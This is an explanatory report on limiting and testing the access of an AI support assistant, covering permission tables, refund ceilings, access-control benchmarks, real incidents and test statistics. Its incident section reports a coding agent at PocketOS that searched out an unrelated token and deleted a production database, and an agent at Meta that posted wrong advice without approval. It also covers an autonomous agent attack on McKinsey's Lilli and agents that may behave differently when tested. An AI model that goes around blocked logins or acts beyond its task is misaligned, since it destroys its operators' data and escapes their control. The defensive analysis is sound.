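A single annotator wrote the correct labels, so some of the mismatch could be reasonable disagreement. That can't explain why the models' own labels also changed between runs. When the researchers had each configuration label the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed. A document's text often shows that it concerns salaries, but not which managers the company trusts to read it. A model could sort the distributor's documents into categories, but department heads would still have to decide who may read them.

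### Tools and the actions the assistant can complete alone

The integrator can give a model a few general tools or many narrow ones. A general tool might run any query in SQL, the standard language for databases. It can answer questions nobody anticipated, and the integrator has only one tool to maintain. A narrow tool might accept an order number and return that order's status. It can't answer unusual questions, but a misled model can't do much else with it.

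For general database tools, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends read-only execution and checks on each query before it runs. It also recommends parameterized queries, in which the program fixes the structure of the query and fills in only values such as the order number. Read-only access prevents changes but may still expose all 120,000 records.

The set of tools can also change during a task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends having the model plan its steps before it reads untrusted material, then giving it only the tool that the current step needs. While it is adding up a total, for example, it should have a calculator and no way to send email. The paper also recommends fixed roles that limit which classes of action an agent may ever perform.

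Planning first helps less with support tickets, because the ticket is both the task and the untrusted material. The distributor's integrator can instead set the plan in advance: find the order, search the returns policy, draft a reply and, if the policy allows, propose a refund. The assistant must then pass any ticket that needs different steps to a person. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for 2,000 tickets a day that are mostly alike.

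Whether the assistant should complete an action alone depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the company can reverse it. If the assistant can issue refunds itself, the customer with the broken tiles gets an answer at night. A person who approves the refunds it drafts will catch some errors, but this adds delay and work, and designing the approval process raises problems of its own.

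Refund ceilings let the assistant issue some refunds without approval while limiting losses. If it can refund up to €100 per ticket, and all 2,000 tickets in a day misled it, the loss could reach €200,000. A daily ceiling of €3,000 limits the loss to that amount, though legitimate refunds will have to wait on a busy day. The payment system should enforce both ceilings. Refunding only to the original payment method would also make fraud less rewarding.

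### When credentials expire

Long-lived credentials are convenient because a key that never expires won't cut off the assistant overnight, and some old systems support nothing else. But anyone who copies such a key can use it until somebody notices, and a contractor's key may still work after the contract ends. A key that expires after 15 minutes is of little use to a thief the next day, though issuing such keys requires extra software that can fail.

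Even when each pass is short, the permission behind it continues, so software that renews passes automatically can keep a connection running for years after anyone needed it. The permission should therefore expire too, perhaps every 90 days, unless a named person renews it. The expiry date should fall on a working day, with a warning beforehand, or staff may notice it only when tickets pile up unanswered. Renewal also prompts someone to check whether the assistant still needs each item, but this benefit is lost if the head of IT simply approves everything each quarter.

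### Can a model enforce the rules itself?

All these limits take work to build. A quicker method is to write the access rules into the model's instructions and rely on it to refuse requests that break them. Researchers have tested this mostly on databases, where software can determine exactly which questions the model is allowed to answer for each person.

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) added access rules to two standard collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD. Each database had four roles. One could read everything, another only some tables, and a third all tables but only some columns. The fourth could see little beyond a few non-sensitive tables. This produced 19,600 queries on 153 Spider databases and 35,800 on 80 BIRD databases.

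The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and three small open models. In one setup, a single model read the rules and either wrote the query or refused. In another, one model wrote the query and a second checked it against the rules. They also trained two of the models on examples of permitted and forbidden requests.

They scored refusals from 0 to 1, with lower scores for models that let forbidden queries through or refused permitted ones. On Spider, when the prompts contained no worked examples, adding the checker raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.88 and Mistral-7B's from 0.60 to 0.87. The paper describes the improvement as consistent, but when the prompts included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini scored lower with the checker than without it on both collections. Training produced the highest score, 0.93 for Mistral-7B on Spider, but the same model scored only 0.66 on BIRD, which it had not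 trained on.

Performance fell as the rules got longer. With the checker, the reported rate of wrongly permitted queries on BIRD rose from 5.5% under short sets of rules (2,700 characters on average) to 33% under long ones (22,700 on average). The 33% is hard to reconcile with the same table's report that the checker caught 97% of forbidden queries under the long rules. The figure would make more sense as a share of the queries the checker approved. Only 53% of the checker's refusals under the long rules were correct, so it probably refused queries wrongly far more often than it permitted them wrongly. On either reading of the 33%, the checker did a poor job of controlling access under the long rules, and a real company's permissions can easily run longer than 22,700 characters.

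*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 21,502 combinations of role and question. Its rules set which columns each role could read or change. The third collection, LiveSQLBench, imitates company workloads and includes tasks that change data.

| Model | Violations on Spider | On BIRD | On LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
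| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 49.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% |

The Qwen model almost never refused, so its violation rate on Spider is close to 47%, the share of cases there that called for a refusal. All the models' rates overstate leakage, because Fei and colleagues count a violation whenever a model should have refused but wrote a query, even if the query used only permitted columns. Nearly two-thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD were of this kind. Such a query reveals nothing forbidden, but the user may unknowingly get the answer to a different question.

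When Fei and colleagues hid the forbidden columns from GPT-5-mini, its violation rate on BIRD rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. The model more often guessed the names of hidden columns or made do with the permitted ones instead of refusing. Training two open models to refuse cut their violations sharply, but both then wrongly refused about a fifth of all cases on Spider.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and more recent work has produced better results. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,215 requests, giving them the full rules, the request and the current state of permissions each time. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model of moderate size, was right on 99.1% of them. It approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and refused ten of the 767 lawful ones. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the forbidden requests. An integrator who switched to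 the smaller model to save money could lose most of this protection without seeing an error message.

When Jing and colleagues added OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard as a second reviewer after Qwen3.5-27B, it caught the one wrong approval but also blocked 171 lawful requests. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed review in a fixed format, it gave no usable decision in at least 117 of 160 cases. Each failure blocked the action, so counting only prevented actions would have made these technical failures look like caution.

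The correct answers in the test of 1,215 requests came from OpenFGA and Cedar, two ordinary programs that apply formal access rules. A company with its rules in that form can run such a program itself, and a model can at best match its answers. Models may be more useful where permission depends on text that a program can't interpret, such as a message handing a case to a colleague. Jing and colleagues tested eight configurations on 160 written cases of this sort, and two got all of them right. The researchers supplied the evidence in those cases, but at the distributor a dishonest customer could write it.

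That difference limits what any accuracy figure can show. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that if a gatekeeper correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. A customer can reword a ticket and resend it until one version works, so the gatekeeper's accuracy on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how well it resists a determined attacker.

Some researchers have tried building access rules into the model through training. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) reports that its method rejected nearly 100% of unauthorized requests in its tests. This is the best evidence for the approach, but an integrator who rents a vendor's model usually can't retrain it this way. *ARBITER* (2025) instead prompts a model to filter document search by role. It reached 85% accuracy on synthetic data, which the paper says is not yet good enough to deploy.

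### Enforcing the rules outside the model

The alternative is to let the model send any request and have other software decide what to return. The database can limit results to the current customer's rows, or a policy layer between the model and the company's systems can check each request. Thornton and colleagues' access check decided all 2,520 cases as its rules required. They present this as evidence that they built the check correctly, not that its rules were good, since the program would have applied bad rules just as exactly. The advantage of such a check is that the wording of a request does not affect the decision, and when a decision is wrong, someone can find and correct the rule or label that caused it.

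Ahmed suggests separate checks on which customer a question concerns, which business area it needs and which fields the user may see. The software should also apply the rules before it shows the user a list of customers with similar names to choose from, because the list can reveal who the company's customers are.

The first drawback is that a blocked query can leave the user without an answer. Fei and colleagues give the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most revenue per employee. The model writes a sensible query that uses the employee table, which the analyst may not read, and the database rejects it. No data leaks, but the analyst sees only an error message. It therefore still helps to tell the model the rules so that it can suggest a permitted question, as long as security doesn't depend on the model following them. Someone must also decide how the system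 handles questions that are only partly permitted. Ahmed lists three options: refusing the whole request, answering the permitted part and explaining what is missing, or asking the user to narrow the question.

Outside controls can also make an agent worse at its job, depending on the design. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a policy layer that can block an agent's action, allow it or ask the user. An agent with this layer completed as many tasks as an unprotected one. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates tools from one another, completed up to 34% fewer and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases on tasks with several tools. Ji and colleagues were comparing their own system with someone else's, but their results suggest that a large loss in performance isn't inevitable.

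The largest cost for a company like the distributor is probably writing the rules and keeping them current. Someone has to decide whether support staff may see credit limits, record the decision in a form the database can apply, and revise it when jobs change. Much of this work was overdue before the company had a model, but the company will likely charge it to the integrator's project.

Even perfect access rules don't control what a model does with information it is allowed to read. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues gave 12 agents 936 office tasks in which some of the available information was unsuitable for the recipient. In one, an agent working for a personnel officer sent a hiring manager details from a candidate's background check. The agents disclosed protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks on a single attempt. The researchers had written the tasks to encourage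 oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. *CI-Work* (2026) found that when GPT-5 had longer source material, it included more of the necessary information but also leaked more.

The best protection against this is to leave out data that the task doesn't need. A reply about broken tiles doesn't require the customer's credit limit, so the assistant should never receive it.

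### A permission table for the distributor

The integrator can put these choices in one table, and the people named in its last column approve them before the assistant goes live. The amounts and periods are examples. With these settings, if the assistant is misled during a run, it can read one customer's details and 3,000 of the 200,000 documents, and issue a €100 refund.

| Item | What the assistant may do | What enforces the limit | Who approves it |
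|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Use its own service account, with a pass for each run that covers only the signed-in customer | Sign-in system and ticket software | Head of IT |
| Customer record | Read that customer's name, delivery address and contact details, but not credit limit or bank details | Row and column rules in the database | Head of customer service and head of IT |
| Orders | Read that customer's orders from the past 24 months | Row rules in the database | Head of customer service and head of IT |
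| Documents | Search 3,000 customer service documents that are safe to quote to outsiders | Separate search index | Head of customer service |
| Replies | Answer the customer through the ticket system, with no other recipients and no attachments | Ticket software | Head of customer service |
| Refunds | Refund up to €100 per ticket to the original payment method, within €3,000 a day for all tickets; draft larger refunds for approval | Payment system | Head of customer service and finance department |
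| Tickets sent by email | Search the 3,000 documents and give general information, with no customer data or refunds | Ticket software | Head of customer service |
| Other tools | None: no free-form database queries, web access or changes to customer records | Connecting software, which leaves these tools out | Head of IT |
| Nightly report | Count unanswered tickets through a second service account that cannot read names or messages | Database permissions | Head of IT |
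| Expiry | Use each pass for 15 minutes; keep both service accounts' permissions for 90 days unless renewed | Sign-in system | Head of IT |

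## How access control has failed in practice

The distributor's permission table protects its data only if the software uses no logins except those the integrator gave it, every route to the data requires a login, nobody steals a login, and staff don't widen access on a model's bad advice. In each of five incidents between August 2025 and October 2026, at least one of these conditions failed. Much of the public information about these incidents comes from the companies involved or from people with a product to sell.

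### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. It was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the cloud host Railway. On April 24, 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. Nobody had asked it to touch the live database.

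An AI agent destroyed PocketOS's production data using a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. The company's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and had left it in a file unrelated to the agent's task. The token could also delete the storage that held the live database.

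When the agent ran into a login that didn't match, it searched for a token, found this one and used it to delete the storage. The single call took nine seconds and deleted the backups along with the database. The most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers came to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

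The loss was obvious almost at once, and within ten minutes Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive publicly on X. When Crane wrote the post more than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Railway did recover it, as Tom's Hardware and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* later reported, so Crane's post is out of date on its most alarming point. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, says the company keeps separate copies at another site and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

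The two accounts also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that every one was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the sign-up steps didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest token. Both may be partly right. Railway's ordinary tokens can be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention one limited to a single kind of action, such as changing domains. A token created to manage the live project's domains might therefore still have been able to delete its database.

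PocketOS had also given the agent written rules. When Crane asked it afterwards why it had deleted the data, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. A model composes such an answer after the event, so the answer is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. It is better evidence that the model had received the rules. The rule it quoted banned destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, so its wording didn't cover deleting storage at a cloud host.

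PocketOS could have prevented the loss by keeping the token out of files the agent could read, or limited it by keeping a recent backup with another company. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since added the same delay for requests from software. Cursor could have required a person's approval for the command. For an integrator, the easiest precaution is to search for stored keys before a coding agent starts work, as in the inventory. The distributor's permission table limits only the support assistant, so the €100 refund limit does not apply to a coding agent that the engineer runs on a laptop holding an administrator's key to the payment system.

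### Lilli and the missing login

Lilli is the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security startup CodeWall, describes it as a system for more than 43,000 employees that searches over 100,000 internal documents and handles more than 500,000 prompts a month. In late February 2026, CodeWall used its own AI agent to attack Lilli, without giving the agent a login. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) notes that a vulnerability program had invited the attack.

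Some routes into Lilli didn't check users' identities, a more basic fault than a badly chosen permission. The Stack quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, who counted 22 access points that required no login. Lilli was also vulnerable to SQL injection, a decades-old technique in which an outsider's input runs as database commands.

CodeWall reports that its agent could read and change the whole live database within two hours. It says the database held 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. CodeWall is the only source for these numbers, and as a startup that sells such tests, it benefits from reporting large ones. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary by an outsider who used only published material, finds the vulnerability credible but the claimed scope not fully evidenced. Some of the confusion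 comes from assuming that the agent read everything it could reach. McKinsey's clients mainly need to know what it read, but an integrator should worry about what it could reach even if it read nothing.

McKinsey learned of the problem from CodeWall on March 1 and closed the exposed access points the next day, according to ig.technology. The repair was fast, but it began with an outside warning that a malicious intruder would not have sent.

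McKinsey's system also had a weakness specific to AI. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that the assistant's instructions were in the same database, so anyone who could change the database could change how Lilli answered. Rai put the number of exposed instruction texts at 95. At the distributor, an intruder with this kind of access could add one sentence to the refund policy in the assistant's instructions. The assistant would keep working, so the change might go unnoticed until finance asked why refunds had risen. The running system should therefore be able to read its instructions but not edit them, and the integrator should keep a record of every change.

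The team that built Lilli could have prevented the intrusion by requiring a login at every access point. A conventional security test would probably have found the gaps. The company that supplied the underlying model could not have done anything about them.

### Drift and tokens held by a supplier

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Companies connected it to Salesforce, where many keep their customer records, and some also connected it to their Google email. Each connection used tokens that let Drift work without anyone signing in.

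Thieves obtained those tokens, which were genuine, so Salesforce had no obvious reason to reject them. The tokens also let the thieves take far more data than a chat with a website visitor would normally require. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the theft included refresh tokens, which software uses to obtain a new access token when the old one expires. Short-lived access tokens give little protection against a thief who can keep renewing them.

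The Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the attacker used the tokens to export large volumes of data stored in companies' Salesforce accounts from at least August 8 to August 18, 2025. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, though fewer may have lost data.

Field Effect, a security company, reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19 and cut all links between Drift and Salesforce the next day, and that on August 28 Google established that the thieves also had tokens for Drift's email feature. A customer who had checked only Salesforce in the first week would have needed to start again. Google advised customers to review every system connected to Drift, replace the credentials and look for signs of intrusion in each. An integrator can do this quickly only if the inventory records what each tool connects to.

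Salesloft was best placed to prevent the theft, since it controlled Drift. A customer's integrator could only have reduced the damage. Where the products allowed it, the integrator could have limited the chat agent to a few fields, blocked bulk exports and accepted the agent's token only from Salesloft's servers.

Suppliers are a common route into companies. In Verizon's 2026 breach report, third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, and fixing half of the weak passwords and permission errors found at third parties took almost eight months. These figures cover suppliers of every kind, so they don't show whether AI suppliers are better or worse. The known thefts with Drift's tokens took place over eleven days, so an integrator who reports a supplier's permission error and waits for the repair may be exposed for much longer than an attacker needs.

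### Binance's internal AI tool

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance reported on November 3 that the attackers had used one of its internal AI tools. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), the fullest summary, shows that the tool helped them get from one engineer's computer to those of two colleagues, but it doesn't explain what the tool was connected to or how the attackers used it.

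A second permission mattered at least as much. One of those colleagues, an engineer on the exchange's wallet team, had a token on his computer that let whoever held it deploy software on Binance's systems. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, called this permission too broad in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

The attack had begun in June, when the same wallet engineer downloaded a tampered version of a developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who the engineer worked with. In September they invited another engineer to interviews for a fake job and got him to download a coding exercise that contained malware. On October 20 they used his computer and the AI tool to take over the two wallet engineers' machines. Nine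 days later they used the stolen token to run a script against the service that authorizes withdrawals. Five wallets lost 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes.

An internal alert about large transfers led Binance to investigate, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). By then the attackers had controlled the wallet engineers' machines for nine days. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and staff had to devise new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorizations. The last theft came nearly four hours after the first. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reports that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by November 3.

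Nearly all of this comes from Binance, whose account changed as the investigation went on. Its first statement, the *Security Incident Update* of October 30, suggested that the attacker had gained access through an engineer's compromised laptop. The report four days later added the AI tool to that account. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, so it evidently considered the old controls inadequate, but an outsider can't tell which control was missing.

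Several people could have stopped the attack. If the AI tool had no need to reach employees' computers, its owners could have prevented it from serving as a route between them. Whoever issued the deployment token could have limited what it could deploy, or required a second person's approval. Segal recommends running unknown code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. He also points out that an engineer who suspects an interview was fake has a reason not to report it, because that means admitting to a job search. He says the company should promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake, similar to the amnesty for shadow AI.

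### Meta and the advice nobody checked

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent could write to the forum, and it posted its answer without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and this opened systems holding sensitive company and user data to unauthorized employees for nearly two hours.

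These details come from the news outlet The Information, as reported in The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale. A spokesperson said that no user data had been misused and that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the access, but only Meta can check this.

Meta also stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself, which Futurism took as an attempt to shift the blame to a human. Meta's statement is accurate but incomplete. A review of only the agent's permissions on the exposed systems would have found nothing wrong, because the second employee already had the power to change those systems.

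Requiring the engineer's approval before the agent posted would have given one person a chance to catch the error. A better safeguard would have been to have a second person review any change that opens user data to more employees, since this also catches bad advice from colleagues and old manuals. The distributor faces the same risk. Suppose its document search stops working and the engineer asks a chatbot for help. The engineer follows the chatbot's suggestion to let the assistant's service account read every folder, and search works again. The assistant can now read 197,000 more documents, although it never had permission to change its own access.

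### Which causes are new

The table sorts the incidents by cause. Binance appears twice because the attackers needed both a stolen credential and a token with too much access.

| Cause | Incidents | What is old | What AI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess permission | PocketOS, Binance | A token could do far more than its purpose required | At PocketOS, an agent searched for a token and used it for something nobody had requested |
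| Missing authentication | Lilli | Access points didn't ask for a login | An intruder could have rewritten the assistant's instructions |
| Stolen credentials | Drift, Binance | Thieves reused genuine credentials | At Binance, an internal AI tool became part of the route |
| Bad advice followed by a person | Meta | An employee acted on a wrong answer | An agent published the answer without approval |

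Of these cases, the Drift theft had the least to do with AI, because thieves could have done the same with tokens from a calendar or mailing-list service. Such thefts may still become more common if companies connect more AI products to their customer records.

PocketOS is the clearest example of a new problem, because the agent looked for another way to continue instead of stopping. An ordinary script that meets a wrong password usually stops with an error message, and someone has to look into it. A careless developer could have used the same token, but most developers would hesitate before deleting storage they didn't recognize. Like the old salary spreadsheet in the open folder, the leftover token had been fairly harmless while only a few developers were likely to find it.

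The Binance incident is harder to classify without knowing how the AI tool worked. If the tool could run commands on colleagues' computers, it posed much the same danger as the remote-support software that IT departments have used for decades. If the attackers tricked it with misleading text, the weakness would be specific to AI. Segal considers this the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI. He also argues that no other step in the attack required a model.

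AI can also help people find the old mistakes. CodeWall reports that its agent broke into Lilli with no human directing it. If such attacks come to take little effort, attackers are more likely to find unprotected access points that nobody would have bothered to look for before.

None of the four incidents with a known mechanism depended on prompt injection, which many of the limits in the permission table guard against. This doesn't show that prompt injection is rare, because an assistant that follows a planted instruction may leave records that look like normal work, whereas a deleted database is hard to miss. Still, an integrator with one free afternoon should probably use it to find stored tokens and test whether every access point requires a login.

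### Why there is no failure rate

Each incident became public for a different reason. Crane was angry with two suppliers, CodeWall wanted to advertise its success, and a journalist reported the Meta incident. Google had to warn Salesloft's customers, and Binance could hardly have hidden the loss of billions. A company whose assistant shows one employee another's salary has no similar reason to disclose it, and may never find out. The five incidents therefore overrepresent dramatic failures and well-known companies.

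Incident databases have the same limitation, because they depend on what others publish. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Meta incident, *Incident 1471*, lists one report and describes the events with "reportedly" and "allegedly". Several outlets covered the story, but articles that repeat the same original account are not separate confirmations.

Nobody has counted the connections that ran without trouble either. Five serious failures would be alarming among 1,000 connections but remarkably few among ten million. Successful defenses are also mostly invisible. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but a blocked email and an intruder caught near the wallets could each count as one, so dividing the one threat known to have succeeded by the total would give a meaningless rate.

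The distributor's assistant will handle about 60,000 tickets in its first month. If staff check a random sample of 600 for lookups of the wrong customer, the integrator can estimate the error rate for this connection, which a collection of public incidents can't provide. A sample that size could easily miss a fault that affects one ticket in 10,000, so the integrator also needs to test for rare failures before the assistant goes live.

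## Testing a connection before release and after every model change

An integrator can test a connection without seeing inside the model. They choose the inputs and inspect the results, including the passages the search returned, the tool calls and any changes in the database.

In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults using difficult or suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in its intended use. A set of hard cases can't give the everyday failure rate, because customers don't send them in the same proportions. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth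 as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

### What an integrator can test from outside

The easiest tests to run don't involve the model. The integrator uses the assistant's own login to try everything the permission table forbids: another customer's orders, a credit limit, a €101 refund, a 31st refund of €100 on the same day, a pass that expired a minute ago. The database or the payment system should refuse each one. If the integrator only asks the assistant to do these things, the model's refusal can hide a missing rule in the database. Permitted requests need checking too, because a broken login would also block the forbidden ones.

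A calculation in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) suggests why this is efficient. Showing by sampling alone that a program fails less than once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. No sampling is needed if a proof covers everything except cases rarer than that. A row rule in the distributor's database isn't a mathematical proof, and an administrator may have set it up wrongly. But a ticket's wording doesn't affect the rule, so a tester can learn more about it from a few dozen direct checks than from thousands of conversations.

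The integrator should then ask the same questions from accounts with different rights. IMDA describes how Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested an internal chatbot this way at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Knovel used seven accounts and four areas of data, and compared the answers that restricted accounts received with those for authorized ones. The chatbot refused an indirect request for data outside the user's area in a fresh session, but granted the same request after several legitimate questions. Repairs closed the leak, but the chatbot then also refused to explain how it reached its answers, although it had given such explanations before. The two companies spent about 290 hours on the project, or roughly seven weeks of work for one full-time engineer.

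The integrator tests the search by planting marker documents in restricted folders. Each contains an invented phrase that occurs nowhere else, such as the name of a fictitious supplier in the board minutes. Software then looks for these phrases in every reply, tool call and retrieved passage. A match proves a leak and shows which folder it came from. Finding no match proves little unless some test questions ask about the planted facts. Checking the retrieved passages matters more than checking the replies, because a model can paraphrase a secret without repeating the phrase.

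The integrator can test the assistant by running past tickets with known outcomes against a copy of the company's systems. The copy should hold no keys to the live systems, or the test could repeat the accident at PocketOS. IMDA recommends checking whether the agent called the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, since a correct reply can follow a wrong action. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) warns against treating a failed lookup as a negative answer. The integrator can check for this mistake by switching off the test database and seeing whether the assistant tells customers that their orders don't exist.

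### How many clean tests are enough

The database can limit the size of a refund but can't check whether it is justified. Suppose the assistant issues an unjustified refund on a share *p* of tickets. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests produce no unjustified refunds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n* it is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 2,000 therefore takes about 6,000 tests with no unjustified refunds.

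The more a failure costs, the lower the bound needs to be. With 300 clean tests, the distributor could still face 20 unjustified refunds a day, worth up to €2,000 at €100 each. With 6,000, the bound falls to one a day. Past tickets make 6,000 tests practical, because software can compare each proposed refund with the decision staff made at the time, and people need to read only the cases where the two differ.

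A single failure raises the number of tests needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control policies, gives an example in which 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, but 77 runs are needed if one fails. By the same method, the distributor would need about 9,500 tests instead of 6,000 if one failed. The integrator should set the number of tests in advance, because adding tests until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence too high.

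The count also depends on how well the testers recognize failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on the harms of medical treatment, recommends asking how thorough a study's detection methods were whenever it finds no harm. If the distributor's check misses half of all unjustified refunds, 6,000 apparently clean tests only support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

Tests are often not independent, because testers create many cases by rewording a few. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of tests in each group of similar cases, and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. If the integrator rewords 240 tickets 25 times each and *ρ* is 0.1, the 6,000 tests carry about as much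 information as 1,765 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 590. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but it is certain that agreement within groups raises the bound.

Real tickets can be related to each other too. Three consecutive days would give the distributor 6,000 tickets, but hundreds might concern one damaged delivery. A random sample from the past year is safer.

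Testing with ordinary tickets, however many, doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who keeps rewording a request. Kaur shows that passing tests on one kind of input puts no limit on failures with another kind, unless the tester can justify a link between them. Tickets with planted instructions are still worth testing because they expose weaknesses, but the refund ceilings have to limit the damage from attacks that nobody thought of.

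### Why one run per case is too few

A language model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so the failures came mainly from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

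These percentages don't predict how the same models would handle support tickets. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, and gave the models no tools. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which would matter to the distributor if the assistant had to judge photographs of broken tiles.

The result matters most to an integrator who runs each test case once and marks it as passed. If the assistant mishandles a certain ticket one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Ten runs would find it about 65% of the time. The integrator should repeat the cases where an error would be serious and reword them as customers might. For the rule of three, 200 tickets run ten times each still count as 200 cases, because repeat runs provide little evidence about other tickets.

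Song proposes that, before release, an agent pass every repeated run of a safety test and score at least 95% on quality tests. Requiring a perfect score is not strict when there are few runs, because ten clean runs out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on that case.

### What a vendor's safety report can add

A vendor's safety report can help an integrator choose a model and decide what to test. If it describes trouble with instructions hidden in web pages, for example, tickets with planted instructions deserve extra testing. But the vendor hasn't seen the distributor's refund policy, permissions or documents, where many failures begin. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* points out that connecting a model to existing data and processes creates more places where something can go wrong.

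The numbers in such reports are also a poor guide to ordinary tickets. Kaur, of the security company APIsec, compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference is not a defect in a test of deliberate misuse.

In nine public disclosures about advanced models, Kaur found only one result that included both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of tests. In that result, for Anthropic's early model Claude 2, four of 328 prompts produced harmful responses. The testers drew five responses to each prompt, so the figure doesn't show what share of responses, which are what users receive, was harmful. An integrator can ask a vendor for these counts and for the settings and safeguards active during the test.

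Tests by the vendor and the integrator can both miss problems because agents may change their behavior during evaluations, as cyber agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The integrator can make this less likely by testing with realistic tickets instead of messages from "Test Customer 1", but can't rule it out, so checks on live tickets remain necessary after release.

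### Retesting after a change

Test results apply to the combination the integrator tested. Zhao includes the model, instructions, search, filters and routing in that combination, and cites evidence that ChatGPT's behavior changed substantially between versions only months apart. The integrator doesn't need to repeat every test after each change.

| Change | What could go wrong | Tests to repeat |
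|---|---|---|
| New model version | Replies, tool calls and reactions to planted instructions change | All tests that involve the model, with several runs of the costly cases |
| Edited instructions | A fix for one kind of ticket breaks another | All automated task tests |
| New documents or data source | Restricted text enters the index, or two policies conflict | Marker documents, account comparisons and questions about the new material |
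| New tool or wider permission | The assistant's reach grows | All forbidden actions, planted instructions and tasks that could use the tool |
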